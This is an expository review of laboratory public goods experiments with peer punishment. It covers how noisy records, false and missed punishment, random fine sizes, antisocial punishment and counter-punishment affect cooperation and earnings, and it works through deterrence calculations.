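# Whether sanctions sustain cooperation among learning agents when punishers make mistakes

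## The public goods game and the mistakes a punisher can make

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by holding back, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. Fishing grounds, tax systems and shared projects at work often have this structure. One remedy is for members of the group, or someone acting for them, to sanction those who hold back. Social scientists have studied such sanctions in the laboratory since the 1980s, mostly with a simple game, and computer scientists have more recently used similar games to study programs that learn.

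In the best-known experiments, punishers know exactly how much each person contributed, but outside the laboratory they often do not. A punisher who relies on hearsay or a faulty record will sometimes fine a contributor or fail to fine a free rider. Whether sanctions can still sustain cooperation depends on how often punishers make mistakes and whether anyone is willing to pay to fine others.

### The game and its payoffs

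In the linear public goods game each of n players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how much of it to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally, so that every token in it earns each member α tokens, whether or not that member paid anything in. If player i pays in gᵢ and the whole group pays in G, then

payoff of player i = (e − gᵢ) + αG, where 1/n < α < 1.

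The dilemma arises because α is between 1/n and 1. A player who contributes a token gets back less than a token, but the group as a whole gets nα tokens, which is more than one.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and an α of 0.4. If all four members contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32, whereas each keeps 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth is a free-rider, a member who takes a share of the pool without contributing to it, the free-rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each. The free-rider would have earned 12 tokens less by contributing. The loss would also have been 12 if the other three had kept everything, since a lone contributor ends with 8 instead of 20. Contributing the full endowment always reduces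 a member's earnings by (1 − α)e, so keeping it is a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the others do. But the free-rider's 12-token gain reduces the other three's combined earnings by 24, and when everyone reasons the same way, all four end with 20 instead of 32.

Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments without punishment in which people started by contributing, on average, between 40 and 60 percent of their endowment. By the final period, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. It seems that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but stop when they see that others don't.

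### What happens when members can punish

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to this game. After contributing, each member saw what every other member had paid in and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point reduced the target's first-stage earnings by a tenth. The punisher paid for the points on a rising scale, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. An arrangement like this, in which each member can pay to reduce the earnings of another member they choose, is called peer punishment.

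The 112 participants, students in Zurich, each played ten periods with the punishment stage and ten without, and the order varied between participants. Forty of them stayed in the same group of four throughout. The computer regrouped the other 72 at random every period, so their chance of meeting the same three people in the next period was less than 0.05 percent. Nobody could build a reputation even in the fixed groups, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in a random order each time.

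| | Average contribution, all periods (of 20) | Average contribution, last period (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed groups, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing groups, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the last period of the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of the participants contributed their whole endowment when punishment was possible, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing when it was not. The fines matched the offence fairly closely. A member of a fixed group who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average was fined 6.8 points on average, losing about two thirds of that period's first-stage earnings. Of 125 sanctions in fixed groups against members who had held something back, 89 percent led to a higher contribution in the next period. The threat of punishment also raised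 contributions by itself, since in the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped as soon as the second stage was introduced, before anyone had been fined.

Punishment took longer to raise earnings, because it costs both the punisher and the punished person money. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth period on, and about 20 percent more by the tenth. Changing groups earned more only in the last two periods, when the gain reached about 10 percent.

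The basic result has held up well, at least in Europe. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a related experiment from 2006 in seven laboratories. Participants chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. In five laboratories, most participants joined the group with sanctions, where cooperation and earnings were higher on average. Results in the other two were weaker but in the same direction.

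Economic theory in its simplest form predicts that nobody will punish or contribute. Contributions are already fixed when the second stage begins, and a fine costs the punisher tokens and brings none back, so a player who cares only about money will not impose one. Other players who foresee this have no reason to fear a fine and will keep their endowments, as they would if there were no second stage. The prediction is the same when a fixed group plays for ten periods. Nobody punishes in the tenth period, so nobody contributes in it. A fine in the ninth therefore cannot raise contributions in the tenth, so nobody punishes or contributes in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

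What the selfish player lacks is a credible threat, one that will be carried out if the occasion arises, because it is binding or because carrying it out then pays. The students in Zurich supplied credibility by being unselfish in a rather unfriendly way: enough of them would pay to hurt a free-rider even when the computer was about to break up the group and draw new ones. Players without such an inclination would need commitment, which means fixing before play what will be done afterwards so that nobody can reconsider. (A mediator, a party that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it, is one way to supply it.)

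Punishment also has its own free-rider problem, because everyone profits when a free-rider starts to contribute but only the punisher pays for it. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, therefore call punishment a second-order public good. They gave eight groups of five a choice between peer punishment and a "police" that members had to finance before they knew what anyone had contributed. After the tenth round, members who contributed but did not punish faced the same fine as free-riders. The police then almost entirely replaced peer punishment, and a majority paid for it in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds. But in other groups that had only the police, extending fines to non-punishers reduced average earnings by about a third.

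### False, missed, unpredictable and antisocial punishment

Participants in Zurich saw every contribution accurately on a screen. When punishers can't be sure what others contributed, punishment can go wrong in several ways that the literature does not always distinguish.

False punishment occurs when a punisher mistakes a contributor for a free-rider and punishes them. Missed punishment occurs when a punisher mistakes a free-rider for a contributor and does not punish them. Both can occur under noisy monitoring, where members see each other's contributions with a known chance of error, but some kinds of noise can cause only one of them. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, designed an experiment in which the public record showed a contributor as a non-contributor one time in ten but never showed a free-rider as a contributor, so the noise could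 cause only false punishment.

In another kind of mistake, the punisher fines the right person but the size of the fine is unpredictable. A free-rider may lose far more than the usual fine or hardly anything.

In antisocial punishment, the punisher knows or believes that the other person contributed and punishes anyway, so it is not a mistake. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, again with groups of four, 20 tokens and an α of 0.4. Groups stayed together for ten periods without punishment and ten with it, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In every city, some participants punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. In some cities, they did so about as harshly as they punished free-riders. Punishment of free-riders varied much less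 between cities than punishment of contributors.

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen cities, with increases that were at least weakly significant, and made no significant difference in the other five. In Boston the average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens without punishment to 18.0 with it, while in Athens it was 6.4 without and 5.7 with. Cities with more antisocial punishment on average tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90).

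How much of this is causal is less certain. Participants in the cities where contributors were later punished most also contributed least in the first period with punishment, before they had any experience of it, so a third factor may explain both. Still, when Herrmann and colleagues compared groups that had started at the same level, an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower in the following periods, or 1.3 tokens once they also allowed for differences between cities. They consider revenge a likely motive in most places, because people who were fined in one period punished contributors more in the next. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance for tax evasion and fare-dodging.

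Their measure is broader than the definition above. It counts every punishment of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher, so when one complete free-rider fines another, the fine counts as antisocial. It also can't distinguish malice from accident. Fehr and Gächter had noticed this difficulty in their own data, where above-average contributors occasionally received punishment points. Their participants could not reward anyone, so every random error showed up as a punishment. Some punishers may have thought even an above-average contribution too low, and some may have wanted to finish ahead of the others. Others may have been taking blind revenge on whoever seemed like the sort of person who had punished them before. Blind revenge can involve both malice and error, because the punisher means to hurt someone but may choose the wrong target.

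The distinction matters because better information about who contributed will reduce false and missed punishment, but it won't stop a punisher who has read the record correctly and resents what it shows.

The phrase "collective punishment" is also ambiguous. It can mean that several people make the decision, as in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), where group members decide by majority vote whether to punish a particular member. A clearer name for this is an "agreement rule", which carries out a punishment only if a set number of members vote for it against the same person. The phrase can also mean that every member of the group is fined, including contributors, as in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023). "Group fine" is a clearer name for this. Bad information affects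 the two differently, because an agreement rule combines several people's impressions of one person before anyone is punished, whereas a group fine can be based on the group's total contribution and need not identify the free-rider.

### When the threat of a fine deters

A short calculation gives the accuracy punishers need when the player they might fine cares only about expected earnings. In a simplified version of the game, each member contributes either the whole endowment or nothing, and k other members have committed to fining anyone who appears to free-ride. Each fine takes P tokens from its target, and each punisher reads a contribution correctly with probability q.

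A player who keeps the endowment has e tokens in hand and expects to lose kqP in fines, because each of the k punishers sees the truth with probability q. A player who pays in gets αe back from the pool and expects to lose k(1 − q)P, because each punisher may mistake them for a free-rider. What the others pay in adds the same amount to both sums and drops out. So does whatever the player spends on fining others, which depends on the others' conduct. Contributing is therefore at least as good as free-riding when

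αe − k(1 − q)P ≥ e − kqP,

which rearranges to

kP(2q − 1) ≥ (1 − α)e.

The right side is what an agent loses by contributing. The left side is how much more a free-rider can expect to pay in fines than a contributor. With perfect information, q is 1 and the left side is kP. At q = 0.5, the punishers do no better than chance, so the left side is zero and no fine, however large, will deter free-riding.

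Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, analyse a game of this kind with parameters very close to the threshold. Each group has four members, each member has an endowment of 20 tokens, and α is 0.5, so the sacrifice from contributing is 10 tokens. A fine takes 15 tokens and costs the punisher 5. When all three other members are ready to punish, kP is 45. Each reading is correct with probability 0.6. The table shows the effect of each type of error alone and of both together.

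| Errors by the three punishers | Expected fines for a free-rider | Expected fines for a contributor | Difference (10 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Each misses a free-rider 40% of the time | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Each misreads a contributor 40% of the time | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Both | 27 | 18 | 9 |

Missed punishment lowers the fine a free-rider expects, while false punishment raises the fine a contributor expects, and a one-token change in either weakens deterrence equally. In this example, either error alone leaves the difference between the two expected fines well above the 10 tokens a player gains by free-riding, but together they reduce it to 9. If the other three contribute, a contributor expects 40 − 18 = 22 tokens and a free-rider 50 − 27 = 23, before the cost of fining others. Mengel and colleagues prove a stronger result for their game: at this level of accuracy, the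 only equilibrium among selfish, risk-neutral players is one in which nobody contributes or commits to punish.

A heavier fine could restore full cooperation, but the group would end up poorer than if everyone had kept their money. At 17 tokens, the left side of the condition rises to 10.2 and the threat deters again. However, a contributor would then expect to lose 3 × 0.4 × 17 = 20.4 tokens to false punishment, while full contribution earns each member only 20 tokens more than no contribution.

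Even the original fine of 15 tokens can deter free riding yet leave the group worse off than it would be without punishment. The fine deters once q reaches about 0.61. But in a group where everyone contributes and is ready to punish, each member expects to lose 60(1 − q) tokens to false punishment, counting both the fines received and the cost of fining others. This loss is smaller than the 20 tokens gained from cooperation only when q is above two thirds, so the fine deters but leaves the group worse off when q is between about 0.61 and 0.67.

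The same calculation can include antisocial punishment. If contributors expect to lose another A tokens to players who deliberately punish them and leave free-riders alone, A is added to the sacrifice on the right-hand side of the condition, and improving q does not remove it. A fine that varies around an average of P does not change the condition, provided that players consider only the average.

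## When the size of the fine is unpredictable

Players seem to respond to how much fines vary as well as to their average size. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) made the size of fines random without changing their mean. Participants saw every contribution correctly but did not know how large a fine would be. With random fines, groups contributed less, punished more and lost almost half their earnings.

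### Fines with a random multiplier

The 320 participants, recruited online from 41 countries, played in 80 groups of four. Each received 10 tokens per round, and each token put in the pool earned every member half a token. After seeing the contributions, each member could spend up to 10 tokens on fining each of the others. In the control groups, every token spent took exactly three from the target. In the other groups, the multiplier for each fine was drawn uniformly from 2 to 4 under low noise, 1 to 5 under medium noise and 0 to 6 under high noise, so the average was always 3. After two practice rounds, participants played 20 paid rounds without knowing the number in advance.

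The paper is unclear about whether groups stayed together. According to one passage, participants were "shuffled each round", but the methods section mentions only that the members' order on the screen changed. The groups almost certainly stayed together, because the analysis uses each group's first-round contribution to predict its contributions in the next nineteen rounds. Still, participants could not tell which member had done what in earlier rounds.

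| | Multiplier always 3 | Multiplier from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per member per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Chance that a member fines anyone in a round | 35% | 53% |
| Spending on fines per member per round | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Spending on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Members who contribute 8 tokens or more | 62% | 31% |

Each member earns 10 tokens a round if nobody contributes or punishes, and 20 if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes. The control groups therefore gained almost nothing from their sanctions, and the groups with high noise would have earned much more if nobody had contributed or punished.

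Heavier punishment explains roughly three quarters of the fall in earnings. According to the regression of contributions on noise, members contributed about 1.2 tokens less under high noise than with a fixed multiplier. Each contributed token adds one token net to the group's earnings, so this cost each member about 1.2 tokens. Members also spent 0.85 tokens more on fines. Each token spent destroys four on average, counting the punisher's own, so the extra fines cost each member another 3.4 tokens.

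The share of high contributors was 35 percent under low noise, 43 percent under medium noise and 31 percent under high noise, so it did not fall steadily as noise rose. By this measure, even a slightly unpredictable fine caused most of the decline in cooperation. Many participants in the noisy groups settled on contributing about half their tokens.

### Why an unchanged average makes this puzzling

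A full free-rider in this game saves 5 tokens compared with a full contributor. To deter free-riding, the other members together must spend at least 1.67 tokens more on fining a free-rider than on fining a contributor, whatever the range of the multiplier. The range also does not change what a risk-neutral punisher gets per token spent.

Risk aversion does not help explain the result either. People who dislike uncertain losses have an extra reason to avoid fines, so as long as punishers mostly fine free-riders, an unpredictable fine should make these people contribute more.

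Salahshour and colleagues suggest two explanations but acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to test them. One comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice in which people become willing to gamble when they face losses. A fine that might turn out small would then deter them less than a fixed fine equal to its average.

This effect is probably too weak to explain why the share of high contributors fell from 62 to 35 percent. If the pain of a fine grew only with its square root, a fine four times as large would hurt only twice as much. A multiplier drawn from 0 to 6 would then deter as well as a fixed multiplier of 2.67, and one drawn from 2 to 4 as well as a fixed 2.97. The narrower range would therefore make fines effectively only one percent smaller. A taste for gambling with losses also does not explain why members spent more on fining people who had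 contributed more than they themselves had.

### Retaliation and unfairness

The other explanation is resentment. A member who receives an unexpectedly heavy fine may think it unfair and punish others in anger in the next round, which gives someone else a grievance. The regressions partly support this explanation. Members who had received more punishment in one round punished more in the next, and they punished both those who had contributed less than they had and those who had contributed more.

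But this link is too weak to account for the effect of noise. In the model for antisocial punishment, the coefficient is 0.03 for each token that others spent on fining a member in the previous round, and 0.46 for each step up in noise, such as from low to medium. One step of noise therefore has the same effect as about 15 more tokens spent on punishing a member. The model also holds the previous round's punishment constant, so something other than immediate retaliation must connect noise with antisocial punishment. For punishment of lower contributors, the noise coefficient is only 0.07 and marginally significant.

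However, the paper describes its measure of past punishment as the amount others spent on fining a member, which under noise can differ greatly from the amount the member lost. Someone who feels unfairly treated presumably reacts to the loss. The random draws would allow a test of this, because two members on whom others spent the same amount can lose very different amounts by chance. If resentment matters, the one who lost more should punish more in the next round. The paper's regressions do not make this comparison.

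Salahshour and colleagues also argue that noise lowers contributions through antisocial punishment. Contributions are 0.39 tokens lower for each additional step of noise. When they control for first-round contributions and both kinds of punishment, the difference shrinks to 0.24 tokens and is no longer significant. But that is a reduction of only about a third, and the loss of significance does not show that the remaining effect is zero. Antisocial punishment was also not randomly assigned to groups, so poor cooperation may have caused some of it, as well as the reverse.

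The design also makes it hard to tell revenge from carelessness. Members could not identify who had fined them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess, and a free-rider would probably suspect the high contributors. Revenge of this kind appears in the data as antisocial punishment, but so do fines handed out carelessly by someone who finds random fines confusing or pointless.

### Earlier experiments with uncertain fines

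An earlier study, Walker and Halloran's *Rewards and Sanctions and the Provision of Public Goods in One-Shot Settings* (2004), compared fines that were certain with fines that might not be carried out, again keeping the average fine the same. It found no significant difference in contributions or in willingness to punish.

*Essays on Institutions for Facilitating Cooperation in the Provision of Public Goods* (Halloran, 2006) describes the experiment, in which 48 students played in groups of four. Each student had 10 tokens worth a dollar each, and every token contributed to the pool paid each group member 50 cents. When fines were certain, a member could spend 20 cents to fine another member 20 cents. When they were uncertain, the same 20 cents bought a 50 percent chance of a 40-cent fine. Members contributed 52 percent of their tokens when fines were certain, 56 percent when they were uncertain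 and 53 percent when fines were impossible.

Fines of a predictable size had no effect here, so there was no effect for uncertainty to weaken. A full free-rider saved 5 dollars, while the average participant was fined about 40 cents. Participants also made all their contribution decisions before anyone could punish, and never saw how others had punished, so no grievance could affect later contributions. Contributions rose significantly in a similar experiment by Halloran, where fines took away twice as much for the same price paid by the punisher.

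In *Punishment with Uncertain Outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Duersch and Servátka (2009) tested a fine closer to the random multiplier. Two players each chose once whether to cooperate. Each could then pay 1 euro to take 2 euros from the other or, in a separate condition, to take either 1 or 3 euros, depending on a coin toss. The cooperation rate was 33 percent with the certain fine and 44 percent with the uncertain one, but the difference was not significant.

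This fine was also too small to deter. A player who betrayed a cooperator earned 8 euros instead of 5 and still had 6 after paying the fine of 2. Only 1 of 70 participants punished when the size of the fine was certain, and 8 of 70 when it was not. Punishment also rose with uncertainty in the online experiment, but the nine punishers here are too few to conclude much. Duersch and Servátka also measured each participant's risk aversion, which predicted neither cooperation nor punishment.

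### When the group knows that fines may fail

Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, did find a large effect in a repeated game, but the average fine changed too. Ninety-six students at Nottingham played ten periods in fixed groups of four, with the same endowment and return from the pool as in Zurich. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In each period, a draw from a bingo cage decided whether all the fines in a group took effect or none did. The chance that they took effect was 100, 80 or 20 percent, depending on the condition. Fines that failed cost the punisher nothing, and the target never learned of them.

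| Chance that fines go ahead | Average contribution (of 20) | Average cost of punishing and being punished | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.2 | 6.0 | 22.8 |
| 80% | 12.7 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 1.6 | 22.5 |

The deterrence condition predicts the collapse at 20 percent. If fines always go ahead, the other three members can cancel a free-rider's 12-token gain with 4 tokens of punishment. They need 5 tokens when fines go ahead 80 percent of the time, and 20 tokens when fines go ahead 20 percent of the time. Even 20 tokens would fail, because a fine could not take more than the target had earned in the first stage. A free-rider among full contributors earns 44 tokens in that stage, so a one-in-five chance of losing them all is an average loss of 8.8 tokens, which is less than the 12-token gain.

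The 80 percent condition is more informative about unpredictability. Each punishment token there takes either 3 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.2, compared with 1.15 under medium noise in the online experiment. The Nottingham fines were therefore about as unpredictable as the online ones and smaller on average, yet contributions were not significantly lower than when fines were certain. Randomness alone does not seem to be enough to undermine cooperation.

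A fine at Nottingham could fail but never took more than the punisher intended, and nobody learned about a failed one, whereas with the random multiplier, half of all fines took more than three tokens for each one spent. This fits the idea that cooperation suffers when fines are larger than people expect. Sousa also reports that punishers in the 20 percent condition almost never punished above-average contributors, while noise in the online experiment increased punishment of contributors.

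The comparison is limited because Sousa had only eight groups per condition, all students in a laboratory, and his participants could follow each member's contributions from period to period. This may have helped punishers aim at the right person. It also let them remember individual members, since they assigned more punishment to those whose earlier fines had failed.

### Counter-punishment by individuals and teams

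If resentment matters, people should also strike back when they can identify their punishers, and they do. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, studied 336 students at the University of York over 15 periods. After the punishment stage they added a counter-punishment stage, in which those who had been fined could pay to fine their punishers in return, again at one token for three. Each group had four members, which were individuals in some groups and teams of three people in others. Teammates discussed each decision for a minute in an online chat, then each submitted a number, and the median became the team's choice.

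Sanctions did not significantly raise contributions or earnings for either individuals or teams. Most first-stage punishment went to members who had contributed less than the group average, but targeting them gave punishers little protection from revenge. Those who punished low contributors lost 1.9 tokens on average to counter-punishment, while those who punished other members lost 2.6, and the difference was not significant. Earlier experiments had found that fear of revenge makes people reluctant to punish. Kamei and Tabero could not measure this effect because they had no condition with punishment but without counter-punishment.

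The chat logs give more direct evidence of motives than regressions can. Two coders independently marked the reasons that team members gave. Anger and similar emotions predicted punishment in the first stage, as did a below-average contribution by the target. Emotion was the only motive that predicted counter-punishment. The multiplier in York was always three, so people do not need an unexpectedly heavy fine to want revenge.

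## When punishers misread who contributed

In the experiments with random fines, punishers could see who had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner ran the most detailed experiment on what happens when punishers cannot be sure, varying both the accuracy of the record and the severity of the fines. Their groups played for 50 rounds. A short experiment could make punishment look worse than it is, because an earlier 50-round experiment with accurate information found that punishment costs more than it brings in for roughly the first ten rounds and pays off afterwards.

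### Fifty rounds with an unreliable record

The participants were 339 students at the University of New South Wales, in fixed groups of three. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and either kept them all or contributed them all. Each contribution earned every member 10 tokens, so a member made 30 tokens a round if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did. The public record of contributions was accurate in half of the conditions, and in the other half it showed one contribution in ten as no contribution. Members knew the error rate, but they learned their earnings only at the end, so they could not use them to work out who had contributed.

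Some groups could not punish. Under regular fines, a member could assign up to five points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, who could not lose more than that round's earnings. Under strong fines, each point took 6 tokens from the target, whose losses could exceed that round's earnings.

| Records | Fines | Average contribution (of 20) | Gain from contributions | Loss to punishment | Net earnings |
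|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | 2.80 | 0 | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 6.20 | 2.54 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 8.81 | 3.36 | 25.45 |
| Noisy | None | 4.04 | 2.02 | 0 | 22.02 |
| Noisy | Regular | 9.60 | 4.80 | 5.70 | 19.10 |
| Noisy | Strong | 16.04 | 8.02 | 4.54 | 23.48 |

All figures are per member per round. Ambrus and Greiner report the contributions and net earnings, and the gains and losses are calculated from them. Each contributed token raises the group's total earnings by half a token. The difference between the resulting earnings and net earnings is the amount lost to fines and the cost of imposing them.

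With accurate records, harsher fines led to higher earnings. Going from regular to strong fines raised the gain from contributions by 2.6 tokens and the loss to punishment by only 0.8. Severe fines can cost little if they are rarely used, and groups whose members all contributed at the start and at the end never punished anyone.

With noisy records, members earned the least under regular fines. Compared with having no fines, regular fines increased the gain from contributions by 2.8 tokens but cost 5.7. Strong fines increased the gain by 6 tokens and cost 4.5, which left members slightly better off than without punishment. Regular fines are expensive because they are too weak to stop free-riding, so members keep paying for them. Strong fines stop most free-riding, but some contributors still look like free-riders in the noisy records, so the cost of punishment never disappears.

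Each condition had only 18 to 20 groups, and some of these differences are uncertain. With noisy records, earnings differed significantly between regular and strong fines (p = 0.033). The drop in earnings from no fines to regular fines is significant in a regression that uses all the rounds, but not in a direct comparison of group averages (p = 0.319). With accurate records, only strong fines raised earnings significantly. More rounds would probably not have helped the groups with noisy records and regular fines, since they contributed less in the last 20 rounds than in the 20 before.

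### The cost of false punishment

False punishment accounts for surprisingly little of this loss. Suppose that all three members of a group always contribute. Each of them gets a wrong record in one round out of ten, and at least one of the three gets one in 27 percent of rounds. Under regular fines, a member with a record of no contribution received 2.24 points on average. Each point costs the group 4 tokens, counting the punisher's own, so the expected loss per member and round is

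0.1 × 2.24 × 4 = 0.9 tokens.

Under strong fines, the average was 1.67 points and each point cost the group 7 tokens, so the loss from false punishment would be 0.1 × 1.67 × 7 = 1.2 tokens. Full cooperation is worth 10 tokens a round to each member, so false punishment would cancel 9 percent of the gain under regular fines and 12 percent under strong ones.

Members with a clean record also received some points, whether out of malice or for something they had done in an earlier round. If this continued in the fully contributing group, the total loss would be about 2.4 tokens under regular fines and 2.8 under strong ones. Members would still earn more than 27 tokens a round, compared with 22 in the noisy groups that could not punish. (The calculation assumes that members of such a group would punish a bad record as heavily as the participants did on average. They might well be more lenient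 if they had rarely seen anyone free-ride.)

So a 10 percent error rate need not ruin a group that has learned to cooperate. But the groups with regular fines did not learn to cooperate, since none of them had everyone contributing both at the start and at the end.

The fines were too low to make free-riding unprofitable. A contributor gave up 10 tokens a round. Under regular fines and noisy records, free-riders lost an average of 6.7 tokens a round to fines and contributors lost 1.8, a difference of 4.9. Under strong fines the difference was 7.6. These averages probably understate the fines that free-riders faced in the groups that cooperated, because much of the free-riding happened in groups that had given up on punishment. They also leave out the risk that other members will stop contributing in response. Still, they make it less surprising that regular fines achieved so little.

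With accurate records and regular fines, each point fined raised a free-rider's chance of contributing in the next round by about 4 percentage points but lowered a contributor's chance by about 10, so a misdirected fine reduced contributions more than a well-aimed one increased them. In the noisy groups, a point discouraged contributors only about a third as much when they could see that their own record had been wrong as when it was correct. People seem to mind a fine less if they can blame the record for it.

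### Very severe fines with accurate records

When records were accurate, strong fines were worth their cost because members seldom had to use them. In an experiment with 96 students at Chapman University, fines were far more severe and members kept using them. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 50 from the target. The students played six rounds in groups of four, and nobody met the same person twice. Each round, they could contribute up to 20 tokens, and each token contributed earned every member 0.4 tokens. Everyone saw every contribution correctly. Participants started with a reserve of 1,500 or 2,000 tokens so they could survive a few fines.

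The average contribution rose from 14 tokens in the first round to more than 19 in the last two. Members assigned no points in 71.5 percent of their decisions about another member. Low contributors received more points than full contributors in every round. By all these measures, the fines worked about as well as milder ones.

The average participant lost 460 tokens over the six rounds, whereas each would have earned 120 if nobody had contributed or punished. Full cooperation gains each member 12 tokens a round, but each punishment point destroys 51, so one point for every four members would use up the entire gain. In the first round, members who had contributed everything received 0.51 points on average, which cost them about 25 tokens. Punishment increased as contributions rose. The average member received 1.5 points in the first round and 3 in the last.

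Severe punishment can therefore be ruinous even when nobody misreads the record, if some of it is antisocial or members fine each other over small shortfalls. However, the experiment lasted only six rounds, and the smallest possible fine was 50 tokens. With more rounds together, groups might have learned to stop fining one another.

### Do people punish less when they are in doubt?

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) tested whether people punish less when they know that the record of contributions may be wrong. The 192 participants in Bonn played ten periods in fixed groups of four. Each period, every member received 20 tokens, and each token contributed to the pool returned 0.4 to every member. Members also received 10 tokens per period that they could keep or spend on punishment, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

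Each member saw a number for every other member's contribution. Depending on the condition, the number was correct 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the computer drew it at random from the other possible contributions. The computer drew separately for each observer, so one member could see a contributor as a free-rider while another saw the true contribution. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, by contrast, everyone saw the same mistake.

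| Chance that a number is correct | Punishment | Average contribution (of 20) | Chance of punishing a given member | Points per punishment | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 2.20 | 56% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 2.07 | 46% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 1.84 | 10% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | – | 46% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | – | 44% |

The last column compares average earnings with the 12 tokens a period that each member would gain from full cooperation without punishment. The figures for the case with accurate numbers and no punishment come from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

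Participants punished more often as the information got worse, though their punishments were slightly milder. Overall, they assigned 0.28 points per opportunity with accurate information, 0.36 with 10 percent errors and 0.46 with 50 percent errors. Only the difference between 0.28 and 0.46 is significant.

Participants did take the doubt into account. Each token by which someone appeared to have contributed less than the punisher raised punishment only about a third as much with 50 percent errors as with accurate numbers. But false numbers also made many generous members look like free-riders, and this increase in apparent offenders outweighed the weaker response to each number. Once Grechenig and colleagues controlled for how far each displayed number was from the punisher's own contribution, the overall level of punishment no longer differed significantly between conditions.

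With 10 percent errors, contributions hardly fell. Earnings fell more, and the gain from punishment that usually appears over time did not appear. With accurate numbers, groups earned 42 percent of the possible gain in the first five periods and 69 percent in the last five. With 10 percent errors, they went from 48 to 44 percent, which was not significantly better than groups without punishment. With 50 percent errors, groups earned significantly less than those that could not punish, even though punishing was optional.

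A number that is correct only half the time still contains some information here, because a wrong number can be any of 20 others. It would contain none if members could only contribute everything or nothing. Suppose that members punish anyone who appears to have contributed less than 10 tokens. Each observer would see such a low number for a complete free-rider 72.5 percent of the time, and for a full contributor 25 percent of the time. To cancel the 12 tokens that a free-rider saves, three punishers who all see a low number must together take about 25 tokens from the target. In a group where everyone contributes fully, each member would then lose 8.4 tokens a period to false punishment, including what they spend on fining others. That would leave 3.6 of the 12 tokens gained from cooperation, less than the 5.3 gained by participants who could not punish.

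With 10 percent errors, the same rule would cost each member only 0.9 tokens and leave a gain of about 11 tokens, twice what the participants achieved. Most of the damage at this error rate therefore came from how people used their fines. At 50 percent, even a group that followed this rule would have done better without fines.

Fines affected people's later contributions in much the same way whatever the error rate. Members who had contributed less than average raised their contribution by 0.7 tokens for each punishment point they received, and the others lowered theirs by almost 0.5 tokens. Participants in Bonn never found out which number a punisher had seen, so they could not tell an honest mistake from spite. This may be why Grechenig and colleagues found no sign that people became more forgiving when errors were common.

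There is some evidence that people punish less when they are unsure who deserves it. In *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in "Noisy" Social Exchange*, Bornstein and Weisel (2010) used a more natural source of doubt. Group members could see exactly what the others contributed, but in one condition they did not know how much each had received to begin with, so they could not tell whether three tokens was all a member had or a small share of ten. When these endowments were private, groups spent about 60 percent as much on punishment as when they were public. Bornstein and Weisel report that punishment had a small and perhaps negligible effect on cooperation when endowments were private, but was highly effective when they were public.

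Outsiders may punish more carefully than people with a stake in the outcome. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe studied a game in which a third party decides whether to punish someone who may have taken money from another player. The quality of the evidence affected the probability of punishment, but the size of the sanction and the amount of harm did not. Unlike the members of a public goods group, the punisher could not have been wronged. The games also differ in other ways, so the punisher's lack of a stake is only one possible explanation.

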